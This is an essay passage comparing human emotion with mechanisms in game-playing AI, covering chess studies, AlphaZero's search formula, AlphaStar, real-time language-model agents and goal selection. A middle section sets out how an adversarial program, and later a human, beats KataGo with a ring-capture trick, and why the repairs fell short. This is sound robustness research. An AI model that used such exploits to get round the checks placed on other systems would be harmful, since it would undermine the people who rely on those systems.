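Researchers can also look for signs of emotion in healthy people as they play. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Oleg Tikhomirov and his colleagues in Moscow began to measure the skin responses of strong chess players as they worked on chess problems. Vasilyev, who took part in the research, describes the method in *Intellectual emotions* (2013). Some of the players were blind and examined the pieces by touch, so their hand movements showed which squares they were considering. They wore a small light on one finger, and a camera recorded its position every four seconds. The researchers also recorded what the players said.

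Players showed little sign of emotion at first, while they were trying out conventional ideas. Strong skin responses came with moments of insight, often around an exclamation such as "Ah, stop!" Players also kept returning to some moves they had called hopeless, and Vasilyev reports that their emotional reactions to these moves were often more accurate than their spoken assessments. When a line of search was going badly, signs of negative emotion built up before the player decided to drop it. Tikhomirov thought the emotion switched the player to a new plan before they had worked out what was wrong with the old one.

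Simon's stopping rule of "discouragement" gives up on a line without any feeling, and a chess program can do the same when the line's score falls too low. The Moscow experiments suggest that discouragement in people may involve the real emotion, but they do not suggest that the emotion does anything the rule could not.

In *Contribution of Oleg K. Tikhomirov to the methodology, theory and experimental practice*, Babaeva, Berezanskaya and colleagues (2013) make the stronger claim that an "emotional solution", a feeling of having found the answer, always comes before the player can put the answer into words. They say it does not occur when a problem only calls for a mechanical search through the alternatives. Vasilyev's description fits this claim less neatly, since he says that large skin responses appeared just after certain exclamations and followed the player's description of the insight.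 The camera recorded the hand every four seconds, so it would be difficult to tell whether touch or emotion came first when they were less than four seconds apart.

Vasilyev's worked example also shows that a feeling of insight can be mistaken. A player was solving a problem in which White could force checkmate in two moves. As he considered moving a bishop to b6, he said "Aha!" and his skin resistance fell from 24 kilohms to about 14, a sign of arousal. But the solution was to move the bishop to d2. The response marked an idea that only seemed promising, though such a signal may be useful in a search.

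Vasilyev gives no sample sizes, so it is hard to judge how often what he reports happened. He also describes no condition in which players had to suppress their emotions, which would have changed the emotion while leaving the chess problem the same. Even with that condition, performance could drop because keeping a straight face takes effort and leaves less attention for the board. A proper comparison would need a second group with an equally distracting task unrelated to emotion.

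A more recent French project, reported in *The Role of Emotion in Problem Solving* (Guntz, Crowley and colleagues, 2018), used cameras and software to read emotions from players' faces. The researchers gave players 11 endgame problems that required checkmate in one to six moves, and obtained 22 usable recordings. The players' expressions changed rapidly from one emotion to another, and did so more often on the harder problems. The researchers had expected players to move slowly from pleasure to frustration as the problems got harder.

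Guntz and colleagues then proposed an explanation that resembles Damasio's. A player can keep only a few groups of pieces in mind at once and has to choose which ones to think about. They suggest that players remember how similar positions made them feel, and that these feelings guide the choice. For example, an unpleasant memory might direct attention to a threat, and a pleasant one to an opportunity.

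The data do not favour this explanation over simpler ones. The weaker players changed expression more often than the experts, although the experts should have remembered more positions to react to. Hard problems may simply upset people, especially those who can't solve them. Guntz and colleagues recruited 23 more players for a second experiment and asked them to explain their thinking after each problem, but the results they present in detail come from two experts. One showed fear and disgust at about the time he realised his position was hopeless, as one would expect whether or not emotion had guided his thinking. Guntz and colleagues call the work preliminary and based on limited data.

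In an earlier pilot study, *Multimodal Observation and Interpretation of Subjects Engaged in Problem Solving*, Guntz (2017) distinguished experts from weaker players with up to 93 per cent accuracy by combining their posture, gaze and emotional expressions. These outward signs are therefore related to a player's skill, but the face of a spectator who isn't playing might also reveal whether they understood the game.

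In all of these experiments, the emotion might guide the search or be a reaction to what the search has found. Deep Blue's evaluation also changed sharply when its search showed that a move lost a piece. A lamp wired to flash at those moments would have matched the discoveries closely without contributing to them. To find out whether a player's emotions are more like the evaluation or the lamp, researchers would have to alter the emotions and see whether the moves change. If the moves got worse, and distraction could not explain it, the argument from chess programs would become stronger, because the programs would have a substitute for something that human players use.

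## Attention allocation inside a game

The Moscow experiments suggest that a chess player's feelings may affect which ideas they pursue and which they drop. A program must make similar choices, because it can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. AlphaZero makes them with a formula, so we can see fairly precisely what kind of attention a board game requires.

### Choosing what to examine next

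AlphaZero builds a tree of possible continuations one visit at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a visit of this kind into four steps. The program follows moves down the existing tree, adds a new position where the tree ends, uses its network to estimate the value of that position, and passes the estimate back to every move along the path. At each position *s* on the way down, it picks the move *a* with the highest score under this rule, which *Chess AI* (2021) gives in full:

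$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

*Q*(*s*,*a*) is the average value from earlier visits to the move. *P*(*s*,*a*) is the probability the network assigned to the move before any search. *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of visits to the move so far, and the sum under the square root is the number of visits to all the moves *b* available in that position. *c* sets how much weight exploration gets.

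The first term is higher for moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves that look promising but have rarely been tried. This bonus shrinks each time the program visits the move and slowly grows while the program visits others.

Suppose the program has divided 100 visits among three moves. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and *c* is 2.5, the starting value in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020).

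| Move | *P* | Visits | *Q* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 74 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 24 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The program visits B next, although A has the higher value. If that visit ends in checkmate against the program, which counts as −1, B's average drops to about 0.08 and its score to 0.37, so the program returns to A. If A's value then stays at 0.20, the program visits A twelve times in a row before it turns to C, whose poor results so far come from only two visits. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits, which here is A.

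This rule does much of what Evans thought emotions do in a search, by determining which branch to explore first and when to leave it for another. A program that divided its visits equally among all legal moves would use most of them on bad moves and play much worse, so chess and Go exercise this kind of attention.

### Deciding how long to think

A program with a clock must also decide when to stop searching. The simplest method is to divide the remaining time by the expected number of moves left. With ten minutes and 40 moves to go, that gives 15 seconds a move. Programs commonly adjust this figure as they search. They may take longer if the best move keeps changing or its score is falling, as in Deep Blue's "panic time". They can also stop early once more searching could not change the choice. For example, if a program has planned 1,000 visits and after 700 the leading move has 500 and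 the next has 150, the remaining 300 visits cannot close the gap of 350.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory of such decisions in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They treated each computation as an action with a cost and a possible benefit. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision, minus the cost of computing. The agent should keep thinking as long as some computation has a positive value, and otherwise act. In the simplest version, which looks only one computation ahead, the value of a computation *k* is

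$$V(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a Q_k(a)\right] - \max_a Q(a) - \text{cost}(k)$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the current estimate for an action, *Q<sub>k</sub>*(*a*) is the estimate after the computation, and E is the average over its possible results.

Suppose move A is worth 0.20 and the program's estimate for move B is 0.10. A closer look at B has a one-in-four chance of showing that it is worth 0.40, and otherwise will show that it is worth 0. Looking closer therefore has a one-in-four chance of improving the choice by 0.20, an average gain of 0.05, and is worth doing if the same time would gain less elsewhere. But if a closer look could only show that B is worth 0.15 or 0.05, the program would play A either way, so a better estimate of B would not improve the choice.

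*Selecting Computations* (2014) describes encouraging results from Russell and Wefald's application of the theory to the board game Othello. AlphaZero's rule is a rougher way to allocate thinking. It comes from earlier work in which, according to *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026), researchers borrowed a rule from the problem of a gambler choosing between slot machines. A gambler loses money on every pull of a bad machine, whereas examining a bad move only takes a program time, so the best rule for one problem need not be the best for the other. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) reports that researchers significantly improved an older kind of tree search by choosing the first move of each visit by the value of the information it would provide.

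Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that a machine could estimate the value of information instead of feeling curious. Game programs support this suggestion, since a mechanism of this general kind works in them, at least for questions about which move to play. But the designer has already settled several things the formula relies on. Every computation on the list concerns the same decision, the same final objective measures its benefit, and the disadvantage of using more time is known or easy to estimate.

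The estimates *P* and *Q* can also be wrong. If both are too low for an important move, the search may visit that move too rarely to correct them.

### A danger that Go programs overlooked

The best-known example of such a mistake comes from KataGo, a public Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, enough to play much better than any human in ordinary games. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games when it made ten million visits per move.

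The attacker is a weak Go player that amateurs can beat. It wins by placing a small group of stones in KataGo's territory and letting KataGo surround the group with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In a game that *Adversarial policies in Go* analyses move by move, KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with replies that someone with only a few months' experience might have found.

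People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports 14 wins in 15 games, with no computer help during play. The claim that Go programs play better than any human therefore holds against ordinary opponents, but not necessarily against someone who has studied this weakness.

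KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it regained much of its success after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against them. They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how often newly trained or retrained attackers won with variants of the ring attack.

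| Defending program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| Some training on rings, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More training on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More training on rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped somewhat. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81 per cent of games when that version made 512 visits per move, but in only 4 per cent when it made 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024), which combines a transformer with the older type of network, also made the original attack much less successful. But Tseng and colleagues found a successful attack against every defence they tried. One of these attacks, which did not use a ring, led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier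 positions then prevented it from taking a stone back.

### Missing alarm or mistaken evaluation?

A person watching KataGo fail to defend a ring of its own stones might feel that it lacks a sense of danger. In Sloman's terms, it might need an alarm that redirects the search when a large group is in trouble. Or the search may already examine the ring, and KataGo misjudges it. One way to tell which is to give the program the dangerous position directly. If it then judged the position correctly, the problem would be that its search had not examined that position during the game.

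KataGo's creator, David Wu, ran a similar test. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he reports that KataGo and three other Go programs badly misjudge test positions containing rings, and that KataGo's error disappears if he breaks the ring, even when the small group inside remains surrounded. The danger to the surrounding group can be similar either way, but KataGo detects it only when the stones do not form a loop. This strongly suggests that the fault is in KataGo's evaluation.

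Wu thinks KataGo's network learned a faulty way to count liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones. A group with no liberties left is captured. Each layer of the network passes information only between neighbouring points, so the network may add up liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. On a ring of stones, the total can go round and include the same liberties again, making the group look safer than it is. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that something like this was happening.

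The vision transformer's losses suggest that this is not the full explanation, since its network does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The losses are consistent with another part of Wu's explanation, that large rings are so rare in ordinary games that a program gets little practice with them. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the attempted repairs, Wu, who developed KataGo, adds that what the program learns from other fights does not carry over well to the many different kinds of ring.

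More search should help a program that can recognize a danger but rarely examines it. It did help KataGo, but not reliably, and in some positions the program missed the right move even after a billion visits. This fits the selection rule. When the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, the search gives little priority to moves that would save it, so the evaluation error also misdirects KataGo's attention.

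A separate alarm might still have prevented some losses if it had judged rings correctly. But an alarm trained on the same games as the rest of the program would probably have the same blind spot, and making it more sensitive would produce false alarms about safe groups. An interrupt would not help either, since KataGo already reassesses the board before every move. A worried human might double-check the ring, but only after seeing some sign that it was in danger.

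KataGo's failure is therefore weak evidence that a Go program needs something like fear. It is better evidence that a program can win nearly all its ordinary games and still have a serious gap in what it detects, even in a game where the rules determine everything that could matter.

### Games that keep moving

In Go, a danger stays on the board until the program replies. An interrupt is useful when something new happens while the agent is thinking, when another need becomes urgent, or when the agent faces a deadline it does not know in advance. Real-time games introduce some of these conditions.

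AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, is probably the best-known test. In 2019 it was rated above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that each action specified what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. The wait averaged 370 milliseconds but could last several seconds. Processing and network delays added about 110 milliseconds between an observation and the resulting action.

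AlphaStar polled the game, choosing each time how long to wait before looking again, and nothing could make it look sooner. Vinyals and Silver, two of its designers, explained in an online discussion that it first learned these waits by imitating human players. To choose a wait well, the agent needs some sense of how likely the situation is to change in the meantime. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that if it chose badly, it could react late to a surprise.

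Polling was good enough for AlphaStar to outrank almost every ranked human player. A player who looks about twice a second will notice most attacks soon enough to respond. As in the earlier example of the agent that thinks in blocks, an interrupt adds nothing when the next look comes before the deadline. StarCraft therefore exercises the ability to notice and deal with sudden events, but AlphaStar's success shows only that frequent looking can replace an interrupt at the game's pace.

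AlphaStar also had to choose where to look. It saw a rough overview of the whole map, but got full information about enemy units only inside a movable camera window. Some actions, such as constructing a building, also worked only inside the window. Moving the camera counted as an action, and the agent could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, so looking at one place left less time for others. Vinyals and colleagues call this an "economy of attention" and report that the camera made AlphaStar play worse. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who advised them, said that when he attacked in several places at once, AlphaStar did not always catch everything.

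However, one layer of AlphaStar's map marked which units were under attack, including those outside the camera window. The agent still had to decide whether to respond, but it did not have to discover for itself that attacks were worth noticing. It could also measure every response by one standard, whether it won the match.

OpenAI Five, a program from the same period, beat a professional team at Dota 2, a real-time game between two teams of five. Vinyals and colleagues note that it did not have to view the game through a camera, used hand-written routines for some parts of the game, and played under simplified rules. It had to react quickly but did not have to choose where to look, so its victory is weaker evidence about attention than AlphaStar's.

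### Language models under time pressure

More recent experiments put language models in games that continue while the models reason, whereas most tests wait however long the model takes to answer. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three such games. In Freeway, the player crosses a road through moving traffic. In Snake, it collects apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it prepares meals with a partner who acts independently. The games measure time in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model generates. After a fixed number of tokens, the game moves on, and if the model has not chosen an action, the game applies a default such as continuing straight ahead.

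Wen and colleagues compared an agent that always answered within the limit with one that reasoned without one. They scored both from 0 to 1, averaged over the three games. The quick agent's score fell from 0.89 on the easy versions to 0.15 on the hard ones. On versions of medium difficulty, the slow agent scored 0.92 when each step lasted 32,000 tokens but only 0.05 when it lasted 4,000. In one game of Snake, the slow agent made a reasonable plan for a position that no longer existed, and the snake hit a wall.

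The proposed remedy, AgileThinker, runs two models side by side. One plans at length while the other reads the latest game state and the unfinished plan, then chooses each action. AgileThinker scored 0.50 on the hard versions and 0.58 at the highest time pressure, much better than either agent alone. But it does not interrupt in Simon's sense, because the quick model acts on new events without suspending the slow model's planning. Running two models at once partly avoids the problem that interrupts solve for a mind that can do only one thing at a time.

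Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, came closer to an interrupt with a single small language model. Whenever the game changed, they inserted the new state into the model's reasoning, even in the middle of a thought. They also trained the model on slow games first and gradually sped them up. The table shows how often this model and two others won at Frogger, another road-crossing game. The task, which none of the models had practised, was to cross and return to the starting point.

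| How the model learned | 400 tokens per step | 200 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In games that waited for it | 49% | 8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| With a fixed limit on reasoning before each action | 97% | 28% | 27% | 24% |
| With updates during reasoning and gradually faster games | 95% | 92% | 88% | 69% |

The first model lost because cars hit it while it was still thinking, never because it made a bad move. The second always acted in time, but at higher speeds it usually lost by moving into danger. The third learned to think longer when that was safe and act sooner when it was not, without anyone setting a fixed ratio of thinking to acting.

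Updates alone were not always enough, and the model sometimes also needed practice at using them quickly. In Snake, on the kinds of task the model had trained on, updates raised its score from 0.56 to 0.94 when a step lasted 200 tokens, but only from 0.54 to 0.57 when it lasted 100. Adding the gradual increase in speed raised the second score to 0.90.

Schneider and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that ordinary training can teach a system to break off one line of thought for another when something changes. The agent learned this from rewards for doing well in the game, with no separate component for fear. But the experiments were small, with one model and two simple games, and they measured time in tokens rather than seconds.

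The game also exercised only part of what Simon's interrupt provides. The model learned to change course, but the game delivered an update at every step, whether or not anything urgent had happened, so the model did not have to monitor for urgent events, decide which ones should interrupt its reasoning, or protect its reasoning from the rest. In Sloman's design, a filter provides that protection. Testing such a filter would require a stream of mostly irrelevant news in which reading each item used up time needed for the game.

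Games therefore exercise the choice of what to think about, where to look and when to stop thinking, including under severe time pressure. In all of these games, however, an event deserves attention only because it affects the score. A designer could add a rival need by asking the agent to answer messages while it plays Snake. But to train the agent on a single score, the designer would have to decide how many apples a missed message is worth, which would make the two needs parts of one objective. An agent without a set exchange rate between its needs would have to compare them some other way.

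## Subgoal prioritisation and goal selection

A chess program never has to weigh its aims against each other without a common measure, because everything it does is measured by the result of the game. Its play can still look as if its goal has changed. It may attack the enemy king for ten moves, then turn to defending its own king when the opponent prepares a counterattack with a rook. If this counts as selecting a goal, programs have been selecting goals without emotion for decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares can add goal selection to the functions of emotion that something else can perform. If the program has only changed its means to the same end, we can learn little from its victories about how an agent comes to have one end rather than another.

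### How a fixed objective sets priorities

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience which actions bring it the most reward. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* gives the standard objective, which is to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(t)$$

*R*(*t*) is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In chess, the only reward is the final score of +1, 0 or −1, and programs such as AlphaZero leave out the discount, so a win counts the same however long it takes.

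Now suppose the program is in situation *s* and could pursue a subgoal *g*, such as attacking. Let *U*(*s*,*g*) be the result it can expect if it pursues *g* for now and plays as well as it can afterwards. With the scores above,

$$U(s,g) = P(\text{win}\mid s,g) - P(\text{loss}\mid s,g)$$

The subgoal with the highest *U* should have priority. The table shows how the opponent's rook could change the ranking. The percentages are invented.

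| Situation | Subgoal | Win | Draw | Loss | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rook moves | Attack | 50% | 30% | 20% | +0.30 |
| Before the rook moves | Defend | 25% | 60% | 15% | +0.10 |
| After the rook moves | Attack | 40% | 10% | 50% | −0.10 |
| After the rook moves | Defend | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0 |

The program should attack at first and defend once the rook has moved. By then the chances of winning and losing have changed, though the scores for a win, a draw and a loss are the same.

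Suppose instead that this is the last round of a tournament, and the player cares only about a prize that requires a win. A draw is then as bad as a loss and should score −1. After the rook moves, attacking is worth 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and defending is worth 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60, so the player should keep attacking. Priorities can therefore change because the board has changed or because the player counts something different as success. A chess program handles changes on the board by itself, but somebody else has to tell it that a draw is no longer good enough. A human player can decide whether the prize matters.

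Deep Blue and AlphaZero compared individual moves and did not keep a list of subgoals. "Attack" and "defence" are names spectators give to runs of moves with something in common. But a program that did use subgoals could rank them in the same way as moves, and would need no other source of priorities.

### Reasons to call it goal selection

Simon's example of a gentleman at dinner gives one reason to count a program's switch to defence as goal selection. The gentleman has several criteria to meet, and Simon saw no need to single out one of them as the goal. By the same reasoning, a program that is defending has defence among its goals, even if defence serves a further purpose. In a footnote, however, Simon limited this point to the short run. He was describing the criteria for stopping a routine, and he allowed that satisfying hunger may in some sense be a more fundamental goal than dining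 in a dinner jacket. His remark therefore supports calling defence a goal, but not calling the switch to defence a choice of ultimate goal.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has compared emotion to something game programs have. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025), he described a man who lost all emotion after brain damage and, rather like EVR, took hours over small decisions such as which socks to wear. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* uses the case to make nearly the opposite point, that evolution can be very robust, because the man remained fine in many ways.

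When Patel asked what corresponds to emotion in machine learning, Sutskever answered that it should be "some kind of a value function thing". In his example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong and can learn from the mistake without waiting for the end of the game. Sutskever suggested that evolution had built emotions into the human value function, and that people may need them to be effective in the world. He thought emotions are useful in so many situations partly because they are simple.

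Taken literally, this comparison supports the argument from games. AlphaZero's estimate of the result is a value function, so if emotion is one too, AlphaZero has a very good substitute for it. But a value function measures progress towards an objective that the agent already has. Losing a piece, for example, is bad only because it makes losing the game more likely. Sutskever also said that anything done with a value function can be done without one, only more slowly, and something that only speeds up learning cannot give an agent its aims.

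Another of his examples suggests that emotions do more than estimate value. He said that hunger, if it counts as an emotion, guides people badly where food is abundant. If hunger only estimated how much good the next meal would do, experience and medical advice should gradually correct it. But people who know that cake is bad for them still want it. Hunger seems to work partly as a reward, so that it is itself part of what makes a person's day go well or badly. Its equivalent in AlphaZero would then be the final score *z*, which comes from the rules of the game, rather than the estimate *v*.

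### An agent that learns its own priorities

In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built an agent that comes closer to having competing needs. They drew on Moors's theory, which explains emotional behaviour as the pursuit of especially important goals, and asked whether an agent could learn for itself which need should come first.

The agent has two parts. The inner part learns how to act when told how much each objective matters. For each possible action *a* in situation *s*, it estimates a list of future rewards, **Q**, with one number for each objective. The outer part looks at the situation and produces a list of weights, **w**, which add up to 1. The agent then takes the action with the highest weighted total:

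$$\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{e}_\theta(s), \qquad a^{*} = \arg\max_a\ \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$$

Here **e**<sub>θ</sub> is the outer network, with adjustable parameters θ. Suppose that walking to a fruit tree is estimated to yield 5 points of achievement and −1 of energy, and walking to a battery 0 and 6. (These figures are invented and held fixed for simplicity, though the estimates actually depend on the weights.) With weights of 0.9 for achievement and 0.1 for energy, the tree scores 4.4 and the battery 0.6. If the weights are reversed, the tree scores −0.4 and the battery 5.4, so the agent goes to the battery instead.

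Liu and colleagues trained the inner part first and froze it, then trained the outer part only on survival, with a reward of 1 for every step the agent stayed alive. They gave it no instruction to prioritise energy when energy was low. They call the weights it learned "emotional preferences", and make clear that they mean a way of regulating priorities and are not claiming that the agent has feelings.

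The main test used a nine-square grid with one fruit tree and one box of batteries. The agent started with six units of energy and used one for every action. A fruit earned it achievement points, and a battery restored its energy. The agent could also ask for help, which ended the game. The table shows averages over 200,000 games.

| How the agent set its priorities | Steps survived | Batteries | Fruits |
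|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights that depend on the situation | 14.97 | 2.11 | 1.37 |
| Hand-written rule: energy first while batteries remain | 14.53 | 2.10 | 1.24 |
| Best fixed weights, half and half | 12.88 | 1.95 | 1.75 |
| Hand-written rule: energy first when energy is low | 11.81 | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| No weights, trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 2.12 | 0.09 |

The learned weights beat every set of fixed weights and both rules, though one rule came close. They also changed sensibly with the situation. The agent put nearly all the weight on energy in more than half of the situations it met. In about 18 per cent it put nearly all the weight on achievement, and in 93 per cent of those no batteries were left.

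An agent trained only to survive sometimes goes after fruit, even though fruit does not keep it alive. This is probably because an inner part whose only goal is energy tends to ask for help once the batteries are gone, since every further step uses energy. Asking for help ends the game early, while switching to fruit keeps the agent going for a few more steps. The agent that Liu and colleagues trained directly to survive almost never went after fruit or asked for help, and it lasted longest.

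Liu and colleagues attribute the directly trained agent's lead to a restriction on the agent with learned weights, whose outer part can choose only among behaviours its inner part has already learned. They prove that the gap would disappear if those behaviours included the best one for every situation. In a second, harder world with a danger zone and a third objective, safety, the agent with learned weights survived for 14.81 steps, compared with 14.24 for the best fixed weights and 16.26 for direct training.

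In that world, the outer part sometimes put its weight on energy even when no battery was left. Liu and colleagues explain that the inner part had little practice at pursuing energy in some of those situations, and that its behaviour there happened to prolong survival. A high weight on energy therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent is looking for energy, because the outer part sets the weight to whatever keeps the agent alive.

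The agent also has no memory. Its priorities last for two or three steps at a time because the situation stays similar, whereas a person frightened by a noise stays wary after it stops. Liu and colleagues list the lack of memory among the limits of their work, along with the artificial worlds and the use of survival as the only higher goal. Within those limits, they have good evidence that an agent can learn when one need should give way to another. Their agent learned this because survival determined how much each need was worth at every moment.

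### Programs that form new goals in StarCraft

Other researchers have built agents that create goals during play, an approach called goal-driven autonomy. Weber, Mateas and Jhala (2010), in *Applying Goal-Driven Autonomy to StarCraft*, describe EISBot, a program that detects when events do not match its expectations, looks for an explanation and forms a goal in response. For example, if it sees the egg of a lurker, a unit that can hide, it infers that the opponent is preparing hidden units and forms the goal of building units that can detect them.

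This sounds much more like goal selection than AlphaZero's formula does, but Weber and colleagues had written the possible responses in advance. EISBot could detect five kinds of surprise, such as an attack or a new type of enemy unit, and had seven possible explanations for them. If-then rules linked these explanations to four kinds of goal: adopt a strategy, expand, attack or retreat. Its overall goal, to destroy its opponent, was the same in every game. EISBot won 73 per cent of 300 games against StarCraft's built-in opponent. It also won 37 of 100 games against people, which placed it above 48 per cent of the players on a competitive server.

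Weber, Mateas and Jhala later replaced much of the program's hand-written knowledge with expectations, explanations and goals learned from expert play (*Learning from demonstration for goal-driven autonomy*, 2012), and the program won far more often. The designers had less work to do in listing the goals, but the goals were still means of winning the game.

The field uses the word "goal" for aims that serve a larger objective. In *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024), an agent in a simulated city after a disaster must form its own goals "to achieve an overall objective", and may replace a goal that has become impossible. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates transient goals, such as a self-driving car's destination, from invariant ones, such as safety, which the car must respect throughout the journey. Both kinds belong to a mission that specifies the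 service the car should provide.

### Three tests

We need a way to tell goal selection from subgoal prioritisation that does not depend on what designers call their programs. Three questions can help:

1. Could the process change the agent's final objective?
2. Can it settle a conflict between aims when nobody has supplied a common scale for comparing them?
3. Can it abandon the task for something else?

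| Agent | Change the final objective | Settle a conflict without a supplied scale | Abandon the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No: the result of the game is the scale | No: at most it can resign |
| Liu and colleagues' agent | No | No: survival is the scale | No: asking for help just ends the game |
| EISBot | No | No: rules decide which goals to form | No |
| A person | Sometimes | Often, if not always well | Yes |

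A chess engine's objective stays the same even when everything else about its play changes. In the tournament example, the engine could not have decided for itself that a draw was worthless. Liu and colleagues' agent can shift all the weight it gives to energy over to fruit, but no experience during a game could lead it to value fruit for its own sake. A person can change in this way. For example, someone who started teaching chess to pay for their own tournaments can come to care more about the pupils than the tournaments.

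Liu and colleagues' agent does best on conflicts because its needs compete, but without the reward for survival, nothing would determine their weights. Liu and colleagues note that most programs with several objectives get their weights from a user, who has then settled the conflict for them. EISBot mostly avoids conflicts because it can pursue only one goal at a time at each of three levels (strategy, economy and tactics). By contrast, nobody tells a person choosing between a job abroad and staying near an ailing father how to weigh a promotion against visits to him.

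An economist might reply that the choice reveals the scale, so if the person goes abroad, the job was worth more to them. One can construct a scale to fit any sufficiently consistent set of choices, but it only describes those choices after the fact. It doesn't explain how the person made them or help the person decide.

Abandoning a task means giving it up for something else, not just stopping. A designer can make an engine resign when its estimated chances fall below some level, but the engine then takes a loss under the rules and has nothing else to turn to. Asking for help is a similar way out in Liu and colleagues' grid. An agent with a built-in order of priorities can go a little further. *R-HTN* (2026) describes "rebellious" planners that pursue a user's goal while checking a set of directives, such as staying out of a red zone. The most adaptive version looks for a new plan that avoids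 the zone and still achieves the goal. A planner that gave up the goal when no such plan existed would be abandoning a task, but only because its designers had ranked the directive above the task. A person who hears that a child is ill can walk out of a tournament without having ranked the two beforehand.

The ability to choose or give up a goal would not help a chess engine win more games, and training that rewards only the result would tend to remove it. Chess programs' failure on these tests is therefore not a design flaw. The same is true of StarCraft programs, even though playing that game well requires constant changes of plan. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes AI systems in general as still driven mostly by prompts, predefined objectives or reward functions.

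### Do people have a fixed objective too?

Perhaps people, like game-playing agents, select only subgoals. Everything they want might serve a single objective that they never chose, in which case a chess player who comes to prefer teaching has only switched subgoals.

The most precise version of this idea concerns the balance of the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state *H* as a list of quantities *h<sub>i</sub>*, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal value *h<sub>i</sub>*\*. The drive *D* measures how far the animal is from the ideal, and the reward *r* for an outcome that changes the state by *K* is the reduction in drive:

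$$D(H)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^{*}-h_i|^{n}\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r = D(H)-D(H+K)$$

The constants *m* and *n* determine how strongly large deviations count. If both are 2, *D* is ordinary straight-line distance, so an animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water has a drive of 5. Drinking 4 units would reduce the drive to 3, a reward of 2, while eating 3 units would reduce it to 4, a reward of 1, so the animal should drink first. The animal can compare hunger and thirst because its body supplies a common scale for both.

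Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as stable as possible. Let *D*<sub>0</sub> be the drive at the start and *D*<sub>1</sub>, *D*<sub>2</sub> and so on the drive after each step, until the animal reaches the ideal state. The total discounted reward is

$$(D_0-D_1)+\gamma(D_1-D_2)+\gamma^{2}(D_2-D_3)+\dots = D_0-(1-\gamma)\,(D_1+\gamma D_2+\gamma^{2}D_3+\dots)$$

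*D*<sub>0</sub> is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, so the total is largest when the discounted sum of the deviations is smallest. The discount is essential to the proof because without it, the total would depend only on where the animal started and finished, and a dangerous detour would not lower it.

The theory can even explain behaviour that seems to upset the balance. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Over eight days, the alcohol lowered their temperature less and less. When the signal came without the alcohol, their temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned the same response.

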